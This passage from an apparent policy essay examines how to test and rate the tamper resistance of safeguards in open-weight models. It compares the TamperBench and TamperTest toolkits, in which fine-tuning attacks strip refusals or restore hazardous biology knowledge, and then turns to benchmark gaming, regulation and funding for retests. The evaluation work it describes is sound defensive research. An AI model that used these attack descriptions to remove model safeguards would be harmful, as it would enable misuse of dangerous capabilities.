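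If testers run an attack ten times, they have only about a 3% chance of missing one that works 30% of the time. The report should also list the attacks that the testers left out. Tse and colleagues name eight ways to change a model's behaviour, and fine-tuning is only one of them.

The retest date matters because the verified effort needed to break the tamper resistance of published weights can only fall. Better attacks reduce it, and the developer cannot strengthen the copies people already have. When a new version involves a material change, such as new training data, new tools for the model or a different form of release, Tse and colleagues advise developers to retest whatever the change affects.

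### Why a model is harder to rate than a safe

Qi and colleagues cite a 15-minute rating for safes. A laboratory could give models a similar rating, such as "1,000 steps, twelve attacks, 2027". Buyers would then have a simple way to compare defences.

Someone who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered model, whereas a burglar who opens one safe has to start again on the next. A model's tamper-resistance rating should therefore state how much effort the most capable likely attacker would need.

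A rating that covers only a weaker threat could still be useful. Qi and colleagues distinguish security against any adversary from safety for the average user, who may remove a safeguard by accident. A company that wants to train a model on its customer-service records would benefit from knowing that the model's refusals usually survive such training. The rating would not be misleading as long as nobody used it to argue that terrorists could not misuse the model.

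### What TamperBench and TamperTest standardise

Two toolkits already provide parts of such a test. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, whose results appeared earlier in the discussion of refusals. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) focuses on hazardous biology knowledge and tracks the model throughout the attack.

| | TamperBench | TamperTest |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard tested in the published results | Refusal of harmful requests | Lack of hazardous biology knowledge |
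| Attacks | Nine kinds, with a search over settings | Four fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps |
| Main result | The most harmful version that keeps its general ability | Average of safety and ability combined, measured every 100 steps |
| If an attack ruins the model | The attack does not count | The model's score falls |

At each point $t$ in the attack, TamperTest multiplies a safety score $S(t)$ by a capability score $C(t)$. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets *wrong*, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The overall score, called the tamper resistance integral, is in effect the average of this product over an attack of length $T$:

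$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

Multiplying the scores for safety and general ability means that a model needs both to score well overall. TAR scored well on safety but came last of eleven models because it had lost so much general ability.

An average over time can also hide a complete failure. Suppose three models keep a constant capability of 0.6. The first keeps its safety score at 0.75, the level of guessing, for all 500 steps. The second drops to 0.35 after 400 steps, and the third drops to 0.35 after only 50. Their overall scores are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.23. The second model scores almost as well as the first, although an attacker could break it with only a few more minutes of training. Dahlgren and Muhamed are right that it resisted longer than the third, but a developer needs the full curve to see how little time that added.

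The published ranking is also weak evidence of whether a defence helped. A Llama 3 model with the LAT defence scored 0.321, and an undefended model scored 0.316, but the undefended model was the slightly different Llama 3.1. With only 100 questions per test, such a small difference could easily be chance. An undefended Phi-3 model came first with 0.358. The safety score is higher for models with less knowledge of biology, so a model that had little to begin with can score well without resisting tampering.

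Some defences are supposed to ruin a model when someone attacks it. Of the two toolkits, TamperBench would count this as a success, while TamperTest would lower the defence's score. TamperBench's approach fits a release decision better, because a ruined model is of little use to an attacker. But the developer must also check that harmless fine-tuning doesn't ruin the model for honest users.

TamperBench's results also depend on how it is set up. When Hossain and colleagues raised their limit on lost general ability from a tenth to a fifth, they found more harmful versions, especially of two small Qwen models. An attacker might well accept the larger loss, so a standard report should give results for several limits. The correlations between their harmfulness measure and three others ranged from 0.54 to 0.71, so a defence tuned to lower scores on that measure might do less well on the others.

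That kind of tuning is the main danger of any public benchmark. In the first example, 10% of fragile defences passed the independent test. If developers study its attacks and adjust their defences until half of the fragile ones pass, the chance that a passing defence is durable falls from 51% to 17%. Testers can limit this by keeping some attacks secret until the developer has submitted its model, and by designing at least one new attack around each defence. A failure on a public benchmark is still informative, even if the developer tuned its defence to pass.

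### Does the rule ask too much?

The rule gives a defence credit only after independent tests. Researchers might object that this will stop people working on new defences, but it should direct effort towards those that survive testing. It still puts early research at a disadvantage, because raising the number of steps that a defence withstands from 50 to 500 may be real scientific progress and yet delay an attacker by only minutes. Grants and publications can reward that progress without anyone claiming that it makes a dangerous model safe to release.

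A more serious complaint is that the rule would block some releases that turn out to be good. It didn't block gpt-oss or Inkling, whose developers both argued for release without counting on the models' refusals to survive tampering. But suppose that the benefit in the earlier example were 60 instead of 40. Release would then need only a 44% chance that the safeguard holds, and a safeguard that passed the independent test would have a 51% chance. A developer who gave it no credit and refused to release would lose about 6 units on average.

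A developer who knew the probabilities should use them and release the model. But nobody knows what share of defences is durable or how often fragile ones pass, and a developer who wants to publish can easily choose favourable figures. Following the rule means losing some benefits of release, but it removes that temptation. Hosted access can preserve part of the benefit, though it doesn't help a hospital that must keep patient records on its own machines or a user without a reliable internet connection. Tse and colleagues count privacy and offline use among the main reasons for publishing weights.

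Even a weak safeguard stops someone who has no idea how to remove it, and Hossain and colleagues found that some defences work against a deliberately weakened attack. But the rule still makes sense for attackers with few skills or resources, because they can search for a model that someone else has already fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of these open-weight text models exist.

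Such a person may be unable to run the very largest models, even using a copy with the safeguards already removed. Tse and colleagues think that hardware costs concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors, who are also best able to remove a safeguard. A developer can count the cost of hardware as a separate obstacle, but should check whether people could get around it by renting cheap machines or using a hosting company.

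Weak safeguards are still worth including when they have few drawbacks. They prevent some impulsive misuse and many accidents, and hosting sites may remove some copies whose safeguards have been stripped out. But the developer shouldn't treat these benefits as a reason to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

### What regulators could require

Regulators could first ask for a test of the model with its safeguards removed. If the risk is acceptable without them, the developer needn't claim or prove that they resist tampering. Only a developer whose case depends on a safeguard would have to submit a report like the one on Lockstep, with independent results at several budgets.

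This order would also keep the testing burden reasonable. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) asks researchers to establish how informative a required test must be, and then to find the least burdensome test that is equally effective. A benchmark that most fragile defences can pass would not be informative enough, however easy it is to run. Tse and colleagues similarly reserve the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and suggest lighter measures for models well below them. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety, which would need to rest on more than the developer's own tests.

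Existing rules in the EU and California don't guarantee officials any time to read the evidence before a developer releases a model's weights. A regulator could require developers who rely on a safeguard to file their evidence, say, 60 days before release. The right period depends on how long a serious retest takes. Developers whose models are acceptable without safeguards would not have to wait.

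A regulator could also require developers to register every outside test when they commission it and to file the result, whatever it is. This would stop a developer from hiring three testers and submitting only the most favourable report. Each accepted claim could also expire on its retest date, so that the developer could not rely on an old result for its next model, though expiry would not retrieve weights already published.

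### Who would pay for retests?

Public grants and donations already support some of this testing. The European Union funded Zloczower and colleagues' study, and Hossain and colleagues received support from Canadian and German public bodies as well as donated computing time. These researchers tested published defences when their projects allowed, but a release decision requires someone to test a particular model by a particular date.

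The earlier example gives an idea of what such tests are worth. Suppose that each unit is worth $1 million, and that two independent teams with unrelated errors test a defence. In about 9% of cases a durable defence passes both tests, and release gains 30 units. In about 0.9% of cases a fragile one slips through, and release loses 60. In all other cases the developer doesn't release. The expected value is

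$$0.09025 \times 30 - 0.009 \times 60 = 2.17$$

so society should be willing to pay up to about $2.2 million for the two tests.

A developer that can release without passing the tests may pay nothing for them. But suppose the law makes release conditional on passing both tests, and the developer keeps a quarter of the benefit, or $10 million. Its chance of passing is about 10%, so the tests are worth roughly $1 million to it, before counting any losses it would bear from a failed safeguard. A legal condition could therefore persuade developers to fund tests they would otherwise skip.

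The developer should pay for testing without choosing the testers. It could pay into a fund from which a regulator hires teams, so that a team's next contract doesn't depend on pleasing the company whose model it tests. At an assumed price of $50,000 per retest, a yearly levy of $100,000 on each of 20 large developers would pay for 40 retests a year. Adaptive attacks on the largest models would probably cost much more, so the fund could charge the developers of those models separately. Universities and small companies that publish defences for research could have their work tested free, since they are the least able to pay and a failure found at the research stage does the least harm.
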